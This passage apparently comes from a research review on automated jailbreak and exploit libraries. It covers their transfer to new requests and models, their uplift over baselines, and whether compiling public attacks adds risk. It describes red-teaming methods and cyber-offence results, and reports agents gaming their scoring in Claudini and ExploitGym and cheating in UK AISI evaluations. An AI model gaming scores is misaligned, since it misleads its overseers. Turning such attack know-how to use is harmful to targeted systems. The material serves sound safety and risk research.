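The three methods without a growing library gained an average of 14.0 points on AdvBench and 13.1 points on HarmBench. By that standard, extra tries could account for about four-fifths of JailbreakSkill's gain on AdvBench and nearly all of it on HarmBench. This estimate is rough because a method with a lower starting rate has more room to improve. A cleaner comparison would also give the initial skills more tries. The first stage used at most 10 of the 16 initial skills on any request, so at least six were untried when the second stage began.

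One result is hard to attribute to extra tries. On AdvBench, JailbreakSkill's success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 13.9 to 62.5 percent, a gain of 48.6 points, while the other four methods gained between 9 and 16 points on the same model. The new skills probably contributed to that gain. On the other four models, JailbreakSkill's average gain on AdvBench was about 9.8 points, less than any of the other methods gained.

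The standard for adding a skill was low, because a skill only had to solve one request that earlier skills had failed on. A skill with a 1 percent chance of success on each of 100 unsolved requests would solve at least one about 63 percent of the time, so some skills could have entered the library by luck.

### Results on new requests

If attack knowledge accumulates, a library should get better at handling requests that were not used to build it. MemoAttack offers some of the most direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues ran it on 400 AdvBench requests in sequence, all against the model Qwen3.5. The average number of attempts per request fell from 19.74 over the first 50 requests to 10.92 over the last 50. Each request was new to the system, and the order was random, so the later requests were not systematically easier. In a separate test on 150 requests, removing the memory cut the success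 rate from 93.3 to 72.0 percent. However, all the requests came from one benchmark, so a library that had learned only patterns specific to AdvBench would show much the same drop in attempts.

*RedDarwin* used a different public set of harmful requests, StrongREJECT, for its final test. The researchers froze the library and tested the five original attacks and 11 descendants with high development scores on 50 of these requests. On the four development models, the descendants' average fell from 91.8 percent in development to 85.0 percent on the new requests, and the originals' average fell from 50.2 to 39.2 percent. The descendants kept their lead, which shows that their advantage was not limited to the requests used in development.

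In *Claudini*, agents developed attacks on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI safety filter, using a single harmful request. The best resulting program succeeded on 32 of 40 new requests, compared with 19 for the best published method. A program from a second, independent run succeeded on 30.

The library of published methods contributed a lot to the agents' progress. In a related experiment, the researchers ran the same agent once with the full collection and once with only one published method, though it could still search the internet. The score, which measured error, reached 0.12 with the full collection and 2.12 with the single method. When the researchers traced the lineage of the new programs, they found that most of the progress came from recombining published methods and adjusting their settings. They saw no fundamentally new type of attack.

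Agents can also raise a score without learning anything useful. Late in one *Claudini* run, the agent ran out of real improvements and began to exploit the scoring. Its error on the development request fell sharply, but its programs did not do well on new requests.

RedEvoAgent overfitted once despite a safeguard. It accepted a new version of its guide only if the version scored higher on a separate set of validation cases, and the researchers kept a third set for the final test. In an experiment with MiniMax-M2.5, the last revision raised the validation score from 18.5 to 28.1, but the test score fell from 28.8 to 20.8. There were only 20 validation cases, so a few lucky results could have produced the higher validation score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the new guide concentrated on fewer tools, which suited the validation cases but not the wider range of test cases.

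*Agent Hacks Agents* reports a related result. In its system, a critic agent regularly reviews the stored explanations. In one setting, removing the critic lowered the success rate during the search only slightly, from 74.0 to 72.5 percent, but success on new cases, with one attempt at each, dropped by 17.8 points. An attack library that performs well while it is growing may therefore be much less useful later.

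Across all settings, the explanations of Mao and colleagues led to successful attacks on 47.0 percent of new cases, compared with 32.8 percent for the strongest of the other automated methods. The researchers also replayed the attacks that came with each benchmark, and the published success rates for these average 37.0 percent. The explanations therefore did about 10 percentage points better than the original attacks overall, but slightly worse on DTap, one of the three benchmarks.

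### Results on new targets

New target models are a harder test than new requests. *RedDarwin* tried its selected skills on three models that the agent had not used during development. Averaged over those three, the descendants succeeded 64.6 percent of the time and the originals 37.5 percent. Over all seven models, the figures were 76.3 and 38.5 percent. The averages conceal a large difference between the new models, which appears when the paper's individual results are grouped by target:

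| Target model | Five originals, mean ASR, % | Eleven descendants, mean ASR, % |
|---|---|---|
| Four development models | 39.2 | 85.0 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 26.8 | 60.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.0 | 45.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 39.6 | 87.5 |

On MiniMax M3, the descendants did as well as they did on the models they came from. On Gemini 3.8 Flash, they had no advantage over the original attacks. One original did unusually well there, at 80 percent, but even without it, the descendants led the other four's average of 37.5 percent by only 8 points.

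Individual skills varied still more. One succeeded in 96.5 percent of development tests but 12 percent of those on Gemini 3.8 Flash, while another rose from 78 to 84 percent. Development scores were a poor guide to which skill would work best on an unfamiliar model. These 11 skills were among the strongest of the 65, so the rest of the library may transfer less well.

JailbreakSkill's results are mixed too. Wen and colleagues tested seven of the new skills that had solved the most requests on fresh requests, with one attempt at each. The skills' average success rate was 36.2 percent on the models they came from, 40.6 percent on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 25.6 percent on GLM 5.2. One skill fell from 44.4 percent on its original target to zero on GLM 5.2. The averages show that some skills carry over to other models, but they don't show that the new skills work better than the 16 the library started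 with.

*Claudini* reports the most impressive transfer. Its agents developed programs on three small models, using random strings of text as the goal. The researchers then ran the programs against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a larger model from a different family, trained to resist instructions that an attacker plants in the text it reads. Neither this model nor the task was used in development. The best programs succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the best published method, after automatic tuning, succeeded on 41.

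In RedEvoAgent, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a finished guide would still help with a different attacking model or a different harness, the software that connects the target model to its tools. The guide raised the success rates of two other attacking models by 5.6 and 7.3 points. In the new harness, the success rate was 80.8 percent without the guide, 90.5 percent with it, and 92.8 percent with a guide developed in that harness. The target model was the same throughout, so these results don't show whether the guide would help against a different one. MemoAttack's researchers state that they did not study transfer between targets.

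Explanations transferred between models better than attacks did, as might be expected, since they include the condition under which they apply. On one benchmark, Mao and colleagues found that explanations from another model achieved 88 percent of the success rate of the target model's own explanations. DeepSeek's explanations had a success rate of 86.7 percent on a MiniMax model, compared with 75.6 percent for MiniMax's own. However, MiniMax's explanations reached only 43.3 percent on Kimi, compared with 71.1 percent for Kimi's own.

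Explanations transferred less reliably between benchmarks. Those from DTap reached 53.7 percent on the AgentHazard benchmark but only 7.7 percent on the third, AgentDyn. AgentDyn is difficult for every method, and even explanations developed on it reached only 20 to 25 percent, depending on the harness. Mao and colleagues attribute the poor transfer from DTap to AgentDyn to differences in the software environment, because some DTap explanations depend on systems that keep a lasting record of changes, and AgentDyn's tasks work differently.

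## How much an attack library adds to what an attacker can do

An attack library that works on new requests and new targets still adds little if its user would have done nearly as well without it.

### Uplift and its baselines

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with a tool than with the best alternative already available. With success rates, it is a subtraction:

uplift = success rate with the library − success rate with the alternative

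People use the word "uplift" in conflicting ways, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out. A paper from RAND, an American research organisation, applies it to any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, applies it to what bad actors could do with AI, and OpenAI has used it for a new model's improvement over an older one. A figure for uplift therefore means little without its baseline, the alternative it is measured against.

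The lowest baseline for measuring what an attack library adds is an attacker with no tool, which for a jailbreak means sending the harmful request unchanged. The gain measured this way includes knowledge that anyone could have read in a paper. Comparing the library with the original papers and their code shows what packaging the attacks into a library adds. A general coding agent, such as Codex or Claude Code, is usually a harder baseline to beat, because it can write and run its own attacks and may have learned many published methods in training. Some attackers also already have a toolkit, such as Metasploit for software or PyRIT for AI models, and the library only helps them if it adds something to that toolkit.

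Uplift is the success rate with the library minus the success rate without it, so a high success rate alone doesn't show how much the library adds. With its whole library, the agent in *RedDarwin* succeeded on all 50 test goals against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using at most four calls to that model per goal. The test without the library used a different target, so the uplift on Sol could be anywhere from zero to 100 points. *RedDarwin* also compares the agent with three other automated methods (TAP, AutoDAN-Turbo and JailbreakSkill), all with a limit of ten calls per goal, and the agent did better than any of them on all three targets. But it was a coding agent that could write new code and change its approach, so its lead reflects its own ability as well as the library.

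### RedDarwin with and without its skills

A small experiment in *RedDarwin* comes closest to measuring how much a library helps an attacker. Two coding agents, Kimi-Code (running Kimi K3) and Grok-Build (running Grok 4.6), attempted 20 goals against Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with up to ten calls to the target per goal. Each agent attempted the goals with no skills and with the full library. Kimi-Code also attempted them with only the 47 skills made from published attacks.

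The paper reports percentages, which convert to these counts out of 20:

| Agent and skills | 1 try | 5 tries | 10 tries | 95% interval at 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Code, none | 4 | 4 | 5 (25%) | 11 to 47% |
| Kimi-Code, 47 originals | 2 | 10 | 10 (50%) | 30 to 70% |
| Kimi-Code, all | 9 | 12 | 15 (75%) | 53 to 89% |
| Grok-Build, none | 2 | 6 | 6 (30%) | 15 to 52% |
| Grok-Build, all | 1 | 9 | 10 (50%) | 30 to 70% |

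The last column uses the Wilson formula, which suits small samples:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is 20 and *z* is 1.96. For 5 successes out of 20, the centre is 0.29 and the half-width is 0.18, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 47 percent.

Uplift is a difference between two such rates, and it needs an interval of its own. Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals, gives:

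| Comparison at 10 tries | Extra goals | Uplift, points | 95% interval, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Code, all skills against none | 10 | 50 | 19 to 70 |
| Kimi-Code, originals against none | 5 | 25 | −5 to 49 |
| Kimi-Code, all skills against originals | 5 | 25 | −5 to 49 |
| Grok-Build, all skills against none | 4 | 20 | −10 to 45 |

Only the top row's interval excludes zero. The intervals assume that each run had a separate set of goals, but the runs presumably shared the same 20. A paired test would be better, and although its result depends on which goals each run solved, it would pass the usual 5 percent threshold even in the worst case. If the full library gained Kimi-Code ten goals and lost it none, the probability of a result this lopsided by chance is 0.002. In the worst case, the library gained 15 goals and lost all five that the agent had solved alone, and the probability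 is 0.04.

The smaller differences aren't statistically significant even if no goals were lost. A gain of five goals gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06, and Grok-Build's gain of four gives 0.125. The sample therefore supports the claim that the full library helped Kimi-Code against this target, but it doesn't establish that the published attacks helped on their own, that the revised and combined skills added anything to them, or that Grok-Build benefited at all. Those effects may well be real, but 20 goals are too few to detect them. Reliably detecting a rise from 30 to 50 percent would take about 90 goals in each condition.

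On the first try, Grok-Build solved one goal with the library and two without it. Kimi-Code solved two with the original skills and four with none. Differences of one or two goals are very weak evidence. They are as consistent with chance as with an agent needing a few tries to find a suitable skill, though *RedDarwin* does conclude that results depend on how well an agent selects and adapts skills.

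Kimi K3 also developed the new skills, so the agent that gained more was using a library its own model had written. The same skills may be less useful to another model. The baseline coding agent had no skills and was not given the 47 papers to read, so some of the 50-point uplift may come from having the published knowledge in any form.

### Exploit stores and plain coding agents

Mai and colleagues ran a larger test on software with TermiAgent, the penetration-testing agent with a store of packaged exploits. Its targets were 230 machines, each with one vulnerable service and up to seven harmless ones. They counted a machine as taken if any of five attempts gave the agent a command line on it. With the open model Qwen3-30B, TermiAgent took 118 machines (51.3 percent) with the exploits packaged from GitHub and 83 (36.1 percent) without them.

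The uplift is 15.2 points, or 42 percent more machines. The 95 percent interval would be about 6 to 24 points if the machines were independent, but they contain only 30 different flaws, so one good exploit can decide the result on several machines and the real uncertainty is larger. The restriction seems to have covered only the GitHub modules, which would leave the agent with its Metasploit exploits and the standard tools on its attacking machine. In that case, the 15 points measure uplift over an existing toolkit, which is a stricter baseline than the one in *RedDarwin*.

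The agent's method of recalling relevant information mattered more than the store. When the researchers kept the store but used a simpler recall method, the agent lost 79 of its 118 machines. The store also explains little of TermiAgent's lead over rival agents. Without its GitHub exploits, TermiAgent still took 83 machines, while VulnBot took five and PentestGPT none with the same model. These rivals were weak baselines. In more than half of its attempts, PentestGPT issued commands with an unfilled placeholder, which caused errors.

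Mai and colleagues tested the effect of the store with only one model. With the full system, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 compromised 137 machines, 19 more than the 30-billion-parameter version. Such a large and unexpected difference between models is a reason to repeat the test of the store on others.

Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, ask how much of a specialised system's success a plain coding agent would achieve with the same model. They used the XBOW benchmark, 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications, each with a hidden string that an agent can obtain only by breaking in. Their plain agent was Codex with its default instructions and no added planner, memory system or exploit modules. They compared its results with the published scores of two specialised systems, MAPTA and PentestGPT V2:

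| Model | Plain Codex, tasks solved in two runs | Solved in at least one run | Specialised system with the same or a similar model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70 and 70 | 81 | MAPTA, 80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 and 82 | 92 | PentestGPT V2, about 88 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96 and 96 | 99 | No matched comparison |

MAPTA beat the average plain run by 9.6 percentage points, and PentestGPT V2 beat it by 5.2. Switching the plain agent from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 added 25 points. A study that compared a new library running on a new model with an older system could easily attribute the model's improvement to the library.

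The two runs also show how much results vary by chance. Codex with GPT-5 solved 70 tasks in each run, but it solved only 59 of them both times, so 22 tasks were solved in just one run. If the runs are independent, this implies a standard deviation of about √(22/2), or 3.3 tasks, in a single run's total. Assuming MAPTA varies as much, its ten-task lead is about 2.5 standard deviations of the difference between the systems, more than chance would usually produce. The same calculation puts PentestGPT V2's lead at about 1.5, which chance could easily explain.

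Dhakal and colleagues did not rerun either specialised system, and they had to repair about 40 of the benchmark's targets, so the scores being compared come from slightly different tests. Each lead also reflects the whole system. PentestGPT V2's 5.2-point lead, for example, combines the effects of its knowledge base, tools, memory and search method.

Extra written guidance did not help the plain agent. Codex solved 70 tasks in each of two runs without detailed security instructions, but 64 and 58 with them. Another version, with the instructions in the system prompt, solved 60 and 68. Neither set of instructions was an attack library, but the results suggest that more security text does not necessarily make an agent better at security work.

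A library of published exploits can't help with a flaw for which nobody has published one. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents develop exploits themselves, using 898 flaws in ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). For each flaw, the agent received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and had two hours to produce an exploit that runs unauthorised code.

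With standard defences off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws (17.5 percent) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120 (13.4 percent). The older GPT-5.4 succeeded on 54, and no other model succeeded on more than 15. When the researchers repeated the solved tasks with the defences on, Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21. Reproducing a known public exploit did not count as success, so these figures are close to what the models can do without an attack library, although the models may remember some public material from their training.

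These models ran without their usual safety filters, under schemes for approved security researchers. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit, and the filters stopped 88.2 percent of its runs before it used any tools. The best alternative to a library therefore depends on whether the attacker has approved access. Attackers without it may have to rely on models whose weights anyone can download. In July 2026, UK AISI found that recent models of this kind performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

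*ExploitGym* includes no runs with an exploit library, so it doesn't show how many of the unsolved flaws a library would have covered. Some of those flaws may not be exploitable.

### Trials with people

All the experiments so far used agents in place of human attackers. To measure how much a tool helps people, researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without it, so that the groups differ in skill and motivation only by chance.

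The most direct evidence in cybersecurity comes from a trial that RAND ran for UK AISI between September 2025 and January 2026, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Half of the 157 participants, who ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds, had access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Participants attempted three simulated attacks, each a chain of steps.

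Most estimates of how much AI helped participants complete a whole attack were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. Hardly anyone finished the harder chains with or without AI, so a moderate benefit could not have been detected there. Novices gained most on the early questions, which the researchers interpret as a sign that AI helped them get started.

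The trial was also too small to rule out useful gains. With about 78 people in each group and a completion rate near 50 percent, it could reliably detect only differences of about 22 percentage points or more, and within one skill level the difference would have to be even larger. Refusals may also have reduced the benefit. Half of the participants with AI received at least one refusal, and 40 percent of those needed three or more follow-up messages.

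A few months later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, with simple instructions that contained no real security knowledge (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours and access to the chatbots available in August 2025.

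The retest had no control group, and the researchers ran the agent themselves, so it doesn't measure what novices would achieve. In one case a model also built on progress an earlier model had left on the target, which saved time and money. Even so, the baseline for an attack library in 2026 is now a coding agent that already solves these challenges, which leaves little for a library to add on similar tasks.

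For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run trials of this kind. The problems the interviewees described included shifting baselines. It is also hard to keep a control group from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, notes that search engines now include AI and that participants can use commercial models after hours. If the control group used AI in either way, the measured uplift would be too small.

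Other studies of people using AI for security work are smaller or not randomised:

- *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one main participant, a systems engineer with no hacking experience, who used an AI security framework called CAI on competition challenges. With one person, the effect of the framework can't be separated from that person's own ability.
- In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), participants used an AI assistant on 17 new challenges while autonomous agents attempted the same set. The study is observational, so it can compare people with agents but can't isolate the effect of the assistant.
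- A pilot for *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) had eight doctoral students repair vulnerable code. They took 13.8 minutes on average with AI and 15.6 without, and half of the AI-assisted repairs passed the security tests, compared with 44 percent of the others.
- In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), non-experts got better at recognising phishing and network intrusions with AI help, but confident wrong answers from the AI made their mistakes worse.

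The largest comparison comes from NeuroGrid, a 72-hour hacking contest with 36 challenges. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, 120 teams with AI agents and 958 human-only teams attempted at least one challenge, and the AI teams completed significantly more challenges. Teams chose which type to register as, so the AI teams may have differed in skill from the start, although Hack The Box, which hosted the contest, calls it a controlled comparison.

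IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams gained most and that less skilled teams had weaker results. In the RAND trial, however, the estimated gains were larger for novices. The two used different tools: NeuroGrid's teams had to direct agents, while RAND's participants asked a chatbot for help. Neither result is strong enough to settle who benefits more.

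None of these studies tested an accumulated attack library. The uplift that one gives to a human attacker, novice or expert, remains unmeasured.

### Where the measurements could mislead

An automated judge's errors matter more as the number of tries grows. If a judge wrongly accepts 2 percent of failed answers, it has an 18 percent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of accepting at least one in ten failed tries. These errors raise the measured success rate most in the condition with the most failures, which in *RedDarwin* is the agent without skills, so they would usually make the library's uplift look smaller. A library could also lead the agent to produce unusual answers that the judge wrongly accepts more often, which would make the uplift look larger. With only 20 goals, each misjudged goal changes a success rate by five percentage points.

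Software tests provide firmer evidence of success, but they need checking too. In *ExploitGym*, Mythos Preview obtained the hidden string on 226 tasks, but on 69 of them it had not properly exploited the intended flaw. Wang and colleagues used two AI judges to look for such cases. On 58 examples labelled by people, one judge agreed with the label every time and the other 56 times. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent with a library could have more opportunities for such shortcuts, because a stored exploit for the wrong flaw might still obtain the hidden string.

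Gains that seem to come from a tool can come from extra computing power. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two simulated networks. Raising the amount of text a model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent and required no technical skill from the operator. *RedDarwin* gave its agents equal numbers of calls to the target, but agents can also do a lot of work between calls, so the computing power they used may have differed.

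Target models and baselines both go out of date quickly. *Paper2Skill* found that the same library can perform very differently on different models, so an uplift measured on Gemini 3.8 Flash may not hold for its successors. Attacking agents are also improving. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a February 2026 UK AISI estimate that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete with 80 percent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, which would be nearly sixfold growth in a year. A stronger agent may need a library less or make better use of one, and existing experiments don't show which.

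A successful test also doesn't prove that an attack would cause harm. If a jailbreak judge accepts an answer that is wrong, incomplete or available through an ordinary search, the library hasn't increased what the attacker can do. The software tests involve real flaws, but nobody defends the machines during the attack. Sperisen and colleagues argue that evaluations now need defenders who can detect an intruder and respond.

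Results for agents may not carry over to people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work, either with only the internet or with AI models as well. Such models score well on biology benchmarks, but 5.2 percent of the AI group completed the work, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Laboratory work takes manual skill, which hacking doesn't, so the gap between models' benchmark scores and how much they help people may be narrower in cybersecurity. That gap also matters less if the attacker can hand over the whole task to an agent.

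### Skill, speed, cost and scale

An attack library could let an attacker do something previously out of reach, or do the same things faster, more cheaply or more often. Experiments on libraries have mostly been about the first of these, and only for agents. *RedDarwin* and Mai and colleagues both counted how many goals or machines an agent succeeded on with and without stored attacks. Anthropic reports that engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete working exploit the next morning. This suggests that the model itself greatly extended what they could do, since the report mentions no attack library, but it's an anecdote without a comparison group.

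The evidence on speed is weaker. In the RAND trial, novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but neither result was statistically significant. Both figures exclude people who never finished. If AI enabled some slower participants to finish, their times would count only in the AI group, so the comparison would understate the speedup.

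For libraries, the nearest measure is the number of tries. Kimi-Code solved nine goals on its first try with the full *RedDarwin* library and five in ten tries without any skills. But Grok-Build solved only one goal on its first try with the library and six in ten tries without it. TermiAgent took about 12 minutes on machines where VulnBot took 63, but Mai and colleagues attribute the difference to how TermiAgent handles memory and planning, not to its exploit store.

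The available cost figures are for whole systems. On the machines that both agents compromised, TermiAgent's cheapest successful attempts cost less than one cent on average and VulnBot's cost about ten cents. Dhakal and colleagues report that MAPTA cost $0.206 per task and plain Codex with GPT-5 cost $0.266. Much of plain Codex's spending went on failed attempts, which cost about 50 cents each, compared with 15 cents for a successful one. A library that helped an agent avoid dead ends could therefore save money even if the agent solved no additional tasks, but none of these comparisons isolates that saving.

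Failures matter even more when an agent has to develop an exploit from scratch. In *ExploitGym*, GPT-5.5's successful runs cost $22.99 on average, but a fair price for an exploit includes the runs that produced nothing:

898 × $34.55 / 120 ≈ $259 per successful exploit

where $34.55 is the average cost across all tasks. For GPT-5.4 the same calculation gives about $423. The newer model was more expensive per task but about 39 percent cheaper per success. A stored exploit that works would avoid most of this expense for the flaw it covers, and the amount it saves falls as models get better at writing their own.

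Scale means more attackers or more attacks from each one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) presents nine models of cyber risk that include both, along with the chance of success and the resulting harm. Its figures for the effect of AI are estimates by human experts and by language models simulating experts, not observations of attackers. Dreadnode's agent let a single operator run hundreds of attacks in a few hours, but there is no count of how many the same operator could run without it. None of the library experiments tested whether a library lets one attacker attack more targets in the same time.

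## Whether collecting public knowledge creates new risk

The usual defence of an attack library is that it contains nothing secret. The argument runs:

1. Every attack in the library is already public.
2. Attackers can already read the papers and code that the attacks came from.
3. Packaging the attacks therefore adds no meaningful risk.

The conclusion also depends on attackers being able to turn what they read into working attacks with little money, time or skill. Most of the disagreement is about whether they can.

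### The argument from public availability

*Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (dos Santos, October 2026) offers a recent example of the defence. It describes NeuroSploit, an open-source penetration testing tool with written playbooks for attacking corporate networks that use Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing users and their access. Dos Santos says that the techniques are "already publicly documented" and that NeuroSploit adds a way to organise the work and check the results, not new attacks.

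But dos Santos also concedes that the playbooks lower the skill barrier. This helps attackers as well as organisations that can't afford specialist testers. The tool's safeguards do little to prevent misuse, because they exist to help authorised testers avoid accidents, and an attacker could remove them from a copy of the code. NeuroSploit runs on commercial models whose providers can see how people use it, but that oversight ends if a user switches to a model on their own computers.

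The concession weakens the argument considerably. If a playbook lets somebody do what used to take an expert, then the public documents weren't enough for that person, even though they described every technique. *Jailbreak Foundry* makes a similar concession in its impact statement, where it describes the attacks as public but acknowledges that it may make them easier to reproduce and run at scale.

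The claim that everything in these libraries is already public holds for *Paper2Skill* and *Jailbreak Foundry*, which copy published methods, but not for *RedDarwin*'s 65 new skills or the new programs in *Claudini*. Anyone defending the release of this new material would have to show that attackers could easily make the same improvements themselves.

### What the paper leaves out

Someone who can read a paper may still be unable to run the attack it describes. *Jailbreak Foundry* compared how well its agents could rebuild five attacks from the papers' text alone and from the text together with the original researchers' code, which the agents read but did not run. The average attack success rate was 66.5 percent from the text alone and 86.3 percent with the code, compared with an average of 77.0 percent reported in the original papers.

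The benefit varied a great deal between attacks:

| Attack (paper's abbreviation) | Gain from having the code, points |
|---|---|
| ABJ | 5.2 |
| EquaCode | 5.3 |
| SATA-ELP | 10.1 |
| SATA-MLM | 34.8 |
| GTA | 48.6 |

Two attacks account for 80 percent of the total gain (83.4 of 104.0 points), and the median gain is only 10.1 points. The paper's figures are also slightly inconsistent, because the individual gains average 20.8 points, one point more than the difference between the two published averages.

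The five attacks are not a representative sample. The researchers picked recent attacks, attacks whose rebuilt versions had most exceeded the success rates reported in their papers, and one older attack for comparison. The rebuilt versions had used the original code, so picking those that most outperformed their papers probably makes code look more useful than it would be for a typical attack.

Eight attacks in the main experiment had no usable official code, so the agent rebuilt them from text alone. Based on the published rates, these versions had an average success rate of 85.6 percent, compared with 90.0 percent in the original papers. The 22 attacks with code averaged about 2.0 points above their papers. This 6.4-point difference between the groups doesn't isolate the effect of code, because the attacks were different and papers without code may describe simpler methods or describe them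 more fully. Still, the results suggest that an agent can often recover most of an attack's reported success rate from the text.

The missing-detail objection is therefore right that a published attack isn't automatically usable. It doesn't show that a library contains anything secret, because the code in the comparison was also public. According to the paper, that code mainly specified low-level choices and did not add new mechanisms. A library saves its user the work of finding the code and making those choices, which matters most to people who couldn't do that work themselves.

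### When a collection is more than its items

Another objection accepts that every item is public but holds that a collection can reveal or enable something its items do not. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) provides some vocabulary for this objection. It defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help somebody cause it, and it distinguishes several forms the information can take. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a suitably prepared person could develop without the details.

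Bostrom's "template hazard" covers information that people pass on by example, as when a firm imitates how a competitor organises its work or a person copies a bad role model. The term does not refer to attack templates, but it can be stretched by analogy to fit an attack library. An agent that loads a skill imitates somebody's way of working, which may include habits no paper spells out. Bostrom offers no evidence about how large such a risk would be.

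The "attention hazard" is a more direct answer to the argument that collecting public knowledge adds no risk. There are countless ways to do harm, and anyone who points out the most promising ones shortens an attacker's search. Bostrom therefore calls it a mistake to assume that discussing an idea can do no further harm once it is public. A library that records how often each attack succeeds against each model gives attackers a shortlist. The success rates in the papers are too hard to compare to provide one.

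Secrecy also has hazards. Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the idea is valuable. His essay lists possible harms without estimating how common or serious they are or weighing them against the benefits of openness. It supports the claim that a collection of public attacks could add risk, but doesn't show that any particular collection does.

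Governments have faced a similar problem with secret information. Section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allowed officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it revealed "an additional association or relationship" that met the ordinary standards for classification and that the individual items did not already reveal. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the previous order had the same wording and that the US Navy had told its classifiers to pay more attention to compilations. The rule covers information that the US government owns or controls, so it does not restrict academic papers and is only a precedent for thinking about them.

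Some classification specialists have opposed classifying collections of unclassified information. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter based on a 1992 article, argues that an adversary can assemble the same public items, so classifying the collection wastes money and damages credibility without protecting anything. On this view, if the collection does reveal a secret, officials made a mistake earlier by leaving all of the pieces unclassified. The chapter also raises the problem of where to draw the line. If the location of one missile silo is unclassified but a list of all 500 is secret, it is unclear whether a list of 23 or 499 should be secret. Anyone who tried to set a number of skills above which a library becomes dangerous would face the same difficulty.

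The courts have not settled the matter. In a 1982 case, a reporter asked for the US Army's readiness ratings for 168 combat units. A district court ordered the Army to release them, reasoning that different people could request the ratings one at a time. An appeals court reversed the decision and accepted the Army's argument that the full set was more sensitive than its parts. *Classification of Compilations of Information* attributes the reversal mostly to the court's deference to the Army's account of its own rules.

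The chapter makes an exception for compilations to which an expert has added substantive information, such as a judgement about which items are reliable. Officials may classify these if the added information is sensitive itself or becomes sensitive in combination with the rest. By this standard, straightforward conversions of published attacks, like those in *Paper2Skill*, would be weak candidates for restriction. A record of which attacks work on which models, or a set of revised and combined attacks, would be a stronger candidate.

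The chapter also considers whether the labour needed to make a compilation could justify classifying it, and rejects the idea for compilations that take no expertise. For scale, one yardstick for substantial effort in declassification decisions during the Manhattan Project was 15 person-years, or 30,000 hours at 2,000 working hours a year. At its average speed, *Jailbreak Foundry* would convert 30 attacks in about 14 hours. That figure covers the agent's running time and leaves out the work of building the system, but by this standard a library of converted papers takes little effort to reproduce.

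The classification rule fits attack libraries imperfectly because it concerns what a compilation reveals. A library can make attacks easier without revealing any new facts, because it saves attackers work.

### Who gains from publication

The effect of saving that work depends on who benefits from it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives a framework for deciding whether a publication helps attackers more than defenders. How much it helps attackers depends on "counterfactual possession", meaning whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other. It also depends on their capacity to absorb and apply the knowledge, which depends partly on how much of what they need is in the publication.

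Publication most helps attackers who have enough skill to use the research but not enough to have worked it out themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone". Its boundaries depend on what researchers release. A new scientific insight mainly helps skilled people who couldn't have reached it themselves, while code mainly helps the less skilled, since an expert could rebuild it from the paper. An attack library adds little insight but many ready-made procedures, so on this account it would mainly help people who can direct an agent but can't turn a paper into a working attack.

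For defenders, the value of a publication also depends on whether a good fix exists and how easily it can spread. Shevlane and Dafoe think disclosing software flaws often favours defence, because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely. They tentatively argue that publishing AI research favours defence less. Their examples are systems that imitate voices or write fake news, which exploit ordinary social trust and so can't be patched.

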